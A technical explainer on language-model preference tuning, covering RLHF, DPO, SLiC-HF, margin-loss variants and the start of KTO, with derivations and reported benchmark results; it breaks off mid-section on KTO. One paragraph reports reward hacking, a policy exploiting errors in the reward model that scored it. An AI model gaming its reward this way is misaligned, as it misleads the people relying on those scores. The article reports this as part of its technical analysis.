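# Preference tuning without pairwise RLHF: KTO, SLiC-HF, and learning from rankings or thumbs-up and thumbs-down

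## How pairwise RLHF and DPO work, and what other feedback exists

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about its responses instead of on examples to copy. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) across a very large body of text. Usually, a person compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a scoring model on many such comparisons, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Other methods keep the comparisons but change the loss, the function that training minimises, or accept different feedback, such as a thumbs-up on one response or a ranking of several. Almost all of them take their notation and much of their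 reasoning from work on pairwise comparisons.

A language model gives every possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the term throughout.

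### The RLHF pipeline

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those responses by minimising −log π(y|x). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for training further. The SFT loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a poor choice between synonyms, and it also teaches the model to imitate any bad examples in the data. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the reference policy, π_ref. Later training starts from the same weights and keeps the model close to π_ref.

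The next step is to collect comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues worked on summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, they drew summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the SFT model and the original poster, and paid labelers to choose the better summary in each pair. The labels are noisy even under close supervision. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Companies have since collected far more of this data. Meta gathered over a million comparisons for its chat model, according to *Llama 2* (2023).

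A reward model turns the choices into numbers. It starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that produces a single score, r(x,y). Fitting the scores takes an assumption about how scores lead to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring one response to another the logistic function σ of their score difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

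Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give one justification: the formula follows if a judge perceives each response's score plus independent random noise of a particular shape (the Gumbel distribution) and picks the higher total. Real preferences can break this assumption, for instance by running in circles. Training the reward model means maximising the likelihood of the observed choices, so the loss is

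$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change any predicted preference, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the reward. This is harmless for RLHF but causes problems for methods that learn from single responses.

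The last step trains the policy to earn high scores without drifting too far from where it began. The KL-regularised objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log-ratio log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), which measures how much more likely training has made a response. A larger coefficient β penalises drift from the reference model more heavily. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. They optimised the objective with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses from the current policy, scores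 them and adjusts their probabilities. Training on samples from the model as it learns is called online training.

Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large. These percentages are win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge, human or model, prefers one system's response to another's. Some of the gain came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their win rates by about five points.

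### The optimal policy in closed form

The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For a fixed prompt, maximising the objective is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

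With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The partition function Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses: A, with a reference probability of 0.8 and a reward of 0, and B, with a reference probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy chooses B about 65% of the time. With β = 5, it chooses B only 23% of the time, and with β = 0.1, almost always. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however high its reward.

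Nobody can apply the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token responses. RLHF avoids computing this sum by sampling responses and updating the model in small steps.

### DPO, and why it needs a pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid both the sum and the reinforcement learning. They took the logarithm of the closed form and solved it for the reward:

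$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward, and two forward passes are enough to compute it. The second term is the intractable one. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Putting the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π\* and writing r̂_θ for its implicit reward gives the DPO loss:

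$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

This is the reward-model loss with the policy's own implicit reward in place of a separate score. DPO trains offline on a fixed set of responses, with no reward model and no sampling. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step's weight is close to 1 when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order and close to 0 when they already separate it well. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

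In the DPO paper's test on Reddit summaries, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as judge, DPO had a win rate of about 61% against the reference summaries, and PPO had 57% at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so this was evidence that DPO could compete with PPO at modest scale.

DPO does not match RLHF exactly, though. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, where the reference policy never produces y₃ and the only data is a preference for y₁ over y₂. Any policy that keeps some probability on y₁ and none on y₂ minimises the DPO loss, even if it puts most of its probability on y₃. The RLHF optimum gives y₃ zero probability. DPO can therefore go wrong when the preference pairs cover the possible responses poorly. It is still used, and in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF,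 Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models trained with it. He says it can lead to a good model but not the best one.

The cancellation is also the source of the difficulty with other feedback. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, the implicit rewards of A and B at the optimum are −0.41 and 0.59, while their true rewards are 0 and 1. Both implicit rewards are too low by β log Z(x), which is 0.41 here and varies by prompt, so only the difference between them is correct.

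Now suppose a user gives B a thumbs-up and nobody labels A, so there is no rejected response whose log-ratio can be subtracted from B's. Training can still raise B's log-ratio, but how high it must be to count as "good" depends on a term that varies by prompt and that nobody can compute exactly. Every method for single responses has to estimate this term, replace it, or use a loss that doesn't depend on it. KTO, the best known of these methods, measures each log-ratio against a reference point.

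### Four kinds of feedback

One post in the Reddit data asks for tips before a first date at the beach. An annotator could judge summaries of the post in four ways.

| Format | Example for the beach post | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Summary A is better than summary B | The size of the gap, and whether either summary is any good |
| Binary label | Thumbs-up for A, with no other summary on show | How good A is, and whether a better summary exists |
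| Numerical rating | A gets 6 out of 7 | Whether another annotator's 6 means the same |
| Ranking | A is best, then C, then B | The size of the gaps, and whether even A is good |

*Llama 2* uses "binary comparisons" to mean comparisons between two responses, whereas binary feedback for KTO is a good-or-bad label on one response. Listwise feedback is a ranking or a set of ratings of three or more responses to the same prompt.

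The main attraction of binary labels is supply. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, argue that they are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. Public research data nevertheless consists mostly of comparisons, rankings and ratings, and four datasets recur in the experiments:

- **Reddit TL;DR** is the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, with 123,169 posts and, by their count, 64,832 human comparisons.
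- **Anthropic-HH** (for "helpful and harmless") comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, taking the more helpful one when they wanted assistance and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour.
- **OpenAssistant** contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers, who also ranked and rated the replies, as Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe.
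- **UltraFeedback** has no human labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, took 63,967 instructions, collected four completions for each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every completion from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

Reported dataset sizes vary between papers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) lists 92,000 Reddit comparisons and a little over 40,000 training examples in each half of Anthropic-HH, while Cui and colleagues list 118,263 pairs for the helpful half alone. Two results "on HH" may therefore rest on quite different data. Cui and colleagues also trained a reward model on GPT-4's scores alone. Across four human-labelled datasets, it picked the response that humans preferred about 67% of the time, which is well above chance and somewhat below the agreement among the Reddit researchers, although the tasks differ.

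### Converting one format into another

Researchers who want to compare methods on the same data usually have to convert it, and each conversion throws something away.

Of the ways to convert feedback into pairs, expanding a ranking loses the least information. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield six. For one of their tests, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and made six pairs per opening. The six pairs preserve the full order, but not the fact that they came from a single judgement. Training treats them as six separate choices, so one careless ranking does more damage than one careless comparison. Long rankings also outweigh short ones, since eight responses produce 28 pairs and two produce one. The Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry, avoids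 this by treating the ranking as a whole.

Ratings lose more information when researchers turn them into pairs, because small and large differences in score get the same label and ties drop out. UltraFeedback's instructions could yield up to 383,802 pairs, six per instruction, but Cui and colleagues count 340,025. Ties are probably the main reason for the gap.

To get binary labels from ratings instead, one can call every response above a threshold good. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this as the simplest way to use scores in KTO, together with extra weight for extreme scores. Without that weight, a threshold of 3 on a five-point scale treats a 3.1 the same as a 5 and as the opposite of a 2.9. If every response to a hard prompt falls below the threshold, the labels also don't show which one was the least bad.

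Much of the evidence for KTO comes from preference pairs split into binary labels. The preferred response is labelled "good" and the rejected one "bad", so n pairs become 2n examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves call the assumption behind these labels naive. The labels treat a relative judgment as an absolute one. If both responses are excellent, the rejected one is still labelled "bad". In the half of Anthropic-HH where people tried to provoke harmful replies, both replies can be harmful, and the less harmful one is then labelled "good". Splitting the pairs also discards the link between the two responses, so the loss can no longer use the fact that they answered the same prompt.

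Unlike real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, split pairs also give every prompt exactly one good and one bad response, so the two classes are perfectly balanced. To check whether KTO benefited from this, Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the pairing in some experiments by keeping only one response per prompt, which cut the OpenAssistant training data by 72%. In another test, they upset the balance by discarding up to 90% of the good examples. The labels still came from comparisons, however. A response was "good" because somebody had ranked it above another one, and a person who had seen it alone might have judged it differently.

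Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels yield pairs only when the same prompt has at least one response with each label. DPO therefore cannot use a log with only one labelled response per prompt.

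## SLiC-HF: a margin loss on pairs

SLiC-HF learns from the same pairwise comparisons as RLHF and DPO and changes only the loss. DPO keeps widening the gap between a preferred response and a rejected one, but with less and less force. SLiC-HF widens it at full force until the gap reaches a fixed size, called the margin, and then stops.

SLiC-HF stands for sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback. Calibration here means adjusting the probabilities a model gives to whole responses until better responses have higher probabilities. The technique comes from *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (2022), which compared pairs of outputs by their similarity to a target text. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used human preference instead.

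### The loss

For a preferred response y_w, a rejected response y_l and a target text y_ref, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$$

The max(0, …) part is a hinge loss. It falls linearly as the gap log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) grows, and is zero once the gap reaches the margin δ. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the loss reaches zero when the model is about 2.7 times as likely to write the preferred response as the rejected one.

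Suppose an annotator prefers summary A of the beach post to summary B, but the fine-tuned model gives B a slightly higher probability. Training might move the two log-probabilities like this:

| Stage | log π(A) | log π(B) | Gap | Hinge term (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −42.0 | −41.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Partway | −41.6 | −41.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Later | −41.2 | −42.4 | 1.2 | 0 |

Partway through, the order is already right, but the gap is still under 1, so the hinge keeps raising A and lowering B as strongly as before. At a gap of 1.2, the hinge term and its gradient are both zero, so the pair has no further effect unless training on other examples shrinks the gap below 1 again. DPO with β = 0.1 would give the same pair a weight of 0.5 at the start and still 0.46 at the end.

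The hinge depends only on the gap between A and B, so it can also reach zero when both fall. If A falls to −50 and B to −55, the margin is satisfied even though the model has become much less likely to write either summary.

The −λ log π_θ(y_ref|x) term counteracts this. It is the ordinary SFT (cross-entropy) loss on a target text y_ref, which is unrelated to the reference policy despite the subscript. It replaces RLHF's KL penalty in keeping the model near its starting point. It needs only the target text, whereas the KL penalty usually requires keeping the reference policy in memory as a second model. But it is a looser constraint, because it holds up the probability of one text per prompt and doesn't directly constrain the probabilities of other responses.

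In the early experiments, the choice of constraint made little difference. Zhao and colleagues report that a KL term performed about as well in the 2022 work. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried five values of λ from 0 to 500, and the win rate under an outside judge stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%. The similar result at 500 is strange, because a term with that much weight should outweigh the hinge loss. They kept the best-scoring checkpoint from each run, which may hide some of the difference.

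### Human pairs or ranked samples

Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of supplying the pairs. SLiC-HF-direct trains on the human comparisons in the Reddit data. It needs no reward model or sampling, so it is hardly more work than fine-tuning. Its weakness is that other models wrote most of the summaries in those pairs, and the model being trained might rarely produce anything like them.

SLiC-HF-sample-rank builds new pairs from the model's own summaries. The fine-tuned model writes eight summaries of each post in the training set, a learned judge ranks them, and the hinge loss trains the policy on the resulting pairs. Human feedback reaches the policy only through the judge. This is still offline training, because all the summaries are sampled from a fixed model before training starts.

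Both candidates for the judge were 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, a family of open text-to-text models from Google, because smaller versions did not train reliably.

The pointwise judge takes a post and one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad". It is trained on the human comparisons, split into binary labels as in many KTO experiments. The probability of "Good" is the score for each of the eight samples, and pairs of higher- and lower-scoring samples become training data for the summarization model.

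The pairwise judge takes a post and two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". It ranks eight samples in a knockout tournament with rounds of four matches, two matches and a final. Each of the seven matches yields one training pair, and the overall winner is the preferred response in three of them.

On held-out human comparisons, the pointwise judge picked the summary that people preferred 71.34% of the time and the pairwise judge 73.23%. Both judges were the same size and were trained on the same comparisons, so the difference of about two points is a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by turning relative judgements into absolute labels. The loss is small here, but it was measured on only one dataset. Both figures are close to the 73% agreement among the researchers who built the Reddit data, so there may have been little room for improvement.

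### The 2023 summarisation experiments

The main experiments used a 770-million-parameter T5 model, tiny by current standards. The pairwise judge compared each system's summaries with the reference summaries, which the Reddit posters had written.

| Training | Average words | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| More SFT, on the human-preferred summaries | 31.2 | 51.65% |
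| More SFT, on the best of 8 samples (pairwise judge) | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF-direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, pointwise judge | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, pairwise judge | 38.0 | 86.21% |

The rows with additional fine-tuning are a control, because that training uses the good responses and leaves out the bad ones. It gains far less than SLiC-HF does, so most of SLiC-HF's improvement seems to come from contrasting good responses with worse ones.

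The absolute win rates are less reliable, because the model that scored them had also labelled the pairs used in the best row. A policy could therefore score higher by learning that model's quirks. The same model was used to select which SLiC-HF-direct checkpoint to report, which mattered because the direct variant's summaries kept getting longer as training continued, even though its loss fell as expected. Zhao and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar summaries in the human data caused this. The sample-rank variant converged without trouble.

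Human raters confirmed the ordering. On 100 posts, they compared the reference summary with summaries from the SFT model, a model with additional fine-tuning, and SLiC-HF-sample-rank. They chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best 73% of the time, and the reference summary came second with 13%. Increasing the model size also helped, at least as measured by the automatic judge. An 11-billion-parameter SLiC-HF model reached 96.10%, compared with 62.34% for SFT at that size. Drawing 64 samples per post instead of 8 added only 0.2 points to the small model's score.

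The comparison with RLHF used summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released from their 6-billion-parameter PPO model. Raters preferred the small SLiC-HF model that used the pairwise judge by 66% to 34%. They preferred the version that used the pointwise judge by 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. The SLiC-HF summaries were longer, at 36.9 words with the pairwise judge against 33.0 for PPO, and the two systems performed about equally once the researchers controlled for length.

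This comparison of whole systems can't isolate the effect of the loss. The architectures differed, the SLiC-HF judge had nearly twice as many parameters as PPO's reward model, and nobody retuned PPO. The two SFT models were at least comparable, since raters favoured the T5 model by only 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. We can reasonably conclude that SLiC-HF could match the 2020 PPO system on this task.

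SLiC-HF did this with a much simpler training setup. In the setup of Stiennon and colleagues, PPO keeps four equally large models in memory: the policy, the reward model, the SFT model, and a value model that estimates how well a partly written response will turn out. It updates two of them at every step. SLiC-HF holds and updates only the policy, which takes a quarter of the memory for weights. Both methods generate on the order of a million summaries, but PPO has to generate them in batches of 512 because the policy changes after each batch. SLiC-HF can generate and rank them all in parallel before training. It still has to run the 11-billion-parameter judge, but outside the training loop.

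### Moving the hinge to log-ratios

The original hinge is sensitive to length because it compares raw log-probabilities, which fall with every additional token. Suppose the preferred summary has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −60, while the rejected one has 15 tokens and a log-probability of −25. The hinge term starts at 36, and training has to make the long summary more probable than the short one to bring it to zero. If the annotator had preferred the short summary, the term would have started at zero and contributed no gradient.

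Liu and colleagues, a group that overlaps heavily with the SLiC-HF team, replaced the log-probabilities with DPO's implicit rewards, which are β times the log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge-norm}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) + \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so all log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of 1, regardless of the responses' lengths. The margin now applies to how far training has moved the two responses' log-probabilities apart, and it equals 1/β in units of the log-ratio. This version also drops the cross-entropy term, which was found to bring no benefit. It needs the reference policy again, which means running a second model during training or computing its log-probabilities in advance.

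In this form, SLiC and DPO differ only in the loss function they apply to the same quantity. Liu and colleagues describe DPO as logistic regression on preferences and the normalised hinge as its support vector machine counterpart; both are standard ways to train a classifier. *LiPO* (2024) traces the normalised hinge to RankSVM, an older method for learning to rank.

They then tested each of the three losses on three sources of pairs: the human pairs, ranked samples from the SFT model, and a filtered set of samples. The filter draws 64 responses from the SFT model and accepts each with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, until it has eight. The accepted responses roughly follow the closed-form optimal policy π\*. An outside judge, Google's PaLM 2-L, compared the outputs of a 770-million-parameter model with the target texts.

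| Data and source of pairs | Plain hinge | Normalised hinge | Logistic (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, human pairs | 60.5% | 66.6% | 67.7% |
| Reddit, SFT samples | 67.3% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Reddit, filtered samples | 69.3% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| Anthropic-HH, human pairs | 15.7% | 22.9% | 24.0% |
| Anthropic-HH, SFT samples | 30.7% | 36.0% | 39.6% |
| Anthropic-HH, filtered samples | 32.6% | 38.6% | 41.0% |

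Normalising helped in every row, and the logistic loss scored slightly higher than the normalised hinge in each. However, human raters found no clear difference between the two, and the hinge won two of three comparisons on a transfer test to news articles. The source of the pairs mattered more than the choice of loss, especially on the dialogue data, where switching from human pairs to the model's own samples added 13 to 16 points under each loss.

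On Reddit, the plain hinge had the highest win rates according to the reward model that labelled the training pairs, and the lowest according to PaLM 2-L. The researchers read this as reward hacking, meaning the policy had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. The result casts some doubt on the 86% from the original experiments, which was measured with the same kind of judge. The test was not an exact rerun, because its default setting corresponds to a margin of 20, whereas the original SLiC-HF used 1.

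### One family of pairwise losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) puts these methods into a single formula. In it, z is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, which is the gap in implicit reward. A pairwise loss is the average of f(z), where the function f slopes downward at zero so that training starts by widening the gap. Three choices of f give existing methods. The last three columns show −f′(z), which is how strongly a training step widens the gap.

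| Method | f(z) | Force at z = −1 | Force at z = 0 | Force at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| SLiC, normalised (hinge) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IPO (squared) | (z − 1)² | 4 | 2 | −2 |

IPO (identity preference optimization) aims for a gap of exactly 1 and shrinks any larger gap, which keeps the gap finite even when annotators are unanimous. The hinge loss ignores pairs whose gap exceeds 1, while DPO keeps widening it. Other classification losses, such as the exponential, produce further methods, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the family to nearly any f with a single minimum.

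The behaviour at large z matters because these losses contain no explicit KL penalty. The policy stays near the reference because the gradient weakens or reverses as the log-ratios grow. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses and data in which y₁ always beats y₂ and y₃, and y₂ always beats y₃. The logistic loss drives the probability of y₁ towards 1 whatever the value of β, while the hinge and squared losses stop short of 1.

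The difference mostly disappears with real preferences, which are rarely unanimous. The same researchers trained summarisation models with six choices of f over a wide range of β, and scored them using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as ground truth. For every f, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, peaking at a similar level and a similar KL divergence. The best β varied from about 1 for the squared loss to about 10 for most of the others. In a separate test with a PaLM 2 judge and 2,000 summaries, the variants performed about equally, and choosing β well mattered more than choosing f. These results apply to the hinge alone, without SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term.

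### Margin losses in 2025 and 2026

The normalised hinge is now mainly an option in DPO software and a baseline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents SLiC-HF in this form, as a one-word change to the settings of the DPO trainer in TRL, a widely used open-source library. This version has neither the cross-entropy term nor the memory saving of the 2023 method.

SLiC tends to trail DPO when used as a baseline. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with both losses on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the SFT model. With Llama-3.1-8B, DPO reached 77.6% on UltraFeedback's test prompts and SLiC 70.7%. With Qwen3-8B, DPO reached 61.4% and SLiC 59.5%, and with a 410-million-parameter model neither loss was consistently ahead. Data selection, the study's main subject, had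 a larger effect. Discarding about a third of the pairs, those that looked too easy, too hard or too noisy for the particular model, raised Llama's win rate to 79.5% with SLiC, above DPO on the full data, and to 84.0% with DPO.

The hinge loss uses the same margin for every pair and does not depend on the absolute probability of the preferred response. Recent work on margins has focused on these two weaknesses.

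In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) replace the fixed margin with an adaptive one. They use a logistic loss and subtract a margin from the gap, so that a pair needs more separation before its weight falls. AMaPO sets this margin separately for each pair at each step. The margin is zero if the pair's gap is at or above the batch average, and it grows the further the gap falls below that average. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers with a baseline's, Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% with AMaPO and 22.0% with SimPO, which uses a constant margin. The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. Removing the rule that gives well-ranked pairs a margin of zero lowered the win rate to 22.3% for the base model but raised it from 46.1% to 48.6% for the instruction-tuned one.

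The other weak point is that the hinge can be satisfied even when both summaries become less probable, as in the worked example. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyses this effect, under the name likelihood displacement, for a class of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, respond with a loss that closely resembles the original SLiC-HF. It has no reference policy and combines a hinge with a cross-entropy term, this time on the preferred response itself. SLIME adds a penalty that stops the probabilities of individual tokens in the rejected response from collapsing, since a rejected answer is often fluent and partly right. It also multiplies the hinge by a smooth gate that weakens it as a pair nears the margin.

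They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that a model judge scores out of 10, SLIME beat DPO with all three, for instance by 6.15 to 5.15 with Gemma3-4B. On Arena-Hard, a collection of difficult user prompts, DPO won with Llama3.2-3B (11.1 to 9.7), and SLIME's leads with the other two were within the margin of error. The paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong. They also ran DPO at only one setting of β, which is a limitation given how much β mattered in Tang and colleagues' results.

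The ablations on Gemma are more informative. Removing the cross-entropy term lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, while removing the hard margin lowered it only to 5.90. Liu and colleagues had dropped the cross-entropy term from SLiC-HF as useless, but it was the most valuable component here. The setups differ in too many ways to say why the results disagree, but one plausible reason is that SLIME trains on other models' responses, whereas the earlier test of λ used the model's own samples, which were already fairly probable.

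Another fix is to give each response its own hinge. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) does this in a loss called APO-hinge-zero, intended for models of around half a billion parameters. One hinge pushes the preferred response's log-ratio up until it is far enough above zero, and the other pushes the rejected response's log-ratio down until it is far enough below. Lowering both log-ratios therefore no longer satisfies the loss. In preliminary experiments, this loss had the best AlpacaEval win rate of the variants tested. It is still trained on pairs, but the formula doesn't require them because each hinge depends on only one response. The drawback is that the threshold is fixed at zero for every prompt, which ignores the prompt-dependent term β log Z(x) that comparing two responses would cancel.

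## KTO: learning from single responses marked good or bad

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs only a prompt, one response and a label of good or bad. Like APO-hinge-zero, it pushes the log-ratios of good responses up and those of bad responses down, but it measures them against a reference point that moves during training. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the idea of a reference point from Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people judge gambles.

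### Prospect theory

A person offered an 80% chance of $100 might settle for a sure $60, although the gamble is worth $80 on average. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains choices like this one. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as the money they already have, and pay little attention to their total wealth. They are less sensitive to changes farther from that point, so going from winning $100 to winning $200 feels like a bigger step than going from $1,100 to $1,200. They are also loss-averse, meaning that "losses loom larger than gains" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992, *Advances in Prospect Theory*).

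The 1992 version of the theory gives the subjective value of an outcome z as

$$v = d^{\,\alpha} \;\text{ for a gain}, \qquad v = -\lambda\, d^{\,\alpha} \;\text{ for a loss}, \qquad d = |z - z_0|$$

Here z₀ is the reference point, d is the outcome's distance from it, α bends the curve, and λ makes it steeper for losses. The median participant had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. At those values, winning $100 is worth about 58 units, winning $200 about 106, and losing $100 about −129. A coin flip that might lose $100 would need a prize of about $250 to be worth taking, ignoring the theory's separate adjustment for how people misjudge probabilities.

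The 2.25 figure for λ came from 25 graduate students who chose between lotteries without real stakes, and later estimates are lower. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports that the estimate from a large 2024 meta-analysis was below 2.25 but above those from earlier reviews, one of which was 1.31.

### From dollars to log-ratios

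KTO borrows the structure of this theory and changes most of the parts.

| Prospect theory | KTO |
|---|---|
| Outcome in dollars | Log-ratio of the response |
| Reference point, often current wealth | z₀, based on the KL divergence from the reference policy |
| Power function with exponent α | Logistic function with steepness β |
| λ makes losses count more | λ_D weights good responses, λ_U weights bad ones |
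| People misjudge probabilities | Left out |

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function because the power function's exponent made optimisation numerically unstable. The logistic function is also concave for gains and convex for losses, but it levels off while the power function keeps growing. The researchers left out the misjudged probabilities, reasoning that people never see the full distribution of a model's responses.

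The two λ weights depend on a response's label ("desirable" or "undesirable"), not on which side of the reference point it falls, so a good response keeps the weight λ_D even when its log-ratio is below z₀. Both weights default to 1, so standard KTO has no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly don't value text the way they value money. Prospect theory is therefore better understood as the inspiration for the loss than as evidence that the loss works.

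Write ρ_θ(x,y) for the log-ratio. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(u) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(-u) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

$$u = \beta\,\big(\rho_\theta(x,y) - z_0\big)$$

λ_y is λ_D for a good response and λ_U for a bad one, and only keeps the loss from going negative. With both weights at 1, a good response has a loss of 0.5 when its log-ratio equals the reference point, close to 0 when it is far above, and close to 1 when it is far below. For a bad response, the loss rises from 0 towards 1 as the log-ratio increases. The coefficient β, usually 0.1, controls how quickly the curve flattens. It is a parameter of the value function here, whereas in DPO it comes from the KL penalty, but in practice it has much the same effect on how far the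 policy drifts.

### The reference point

In principle, z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy for the given prompt, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. A good response therefore counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds that average.

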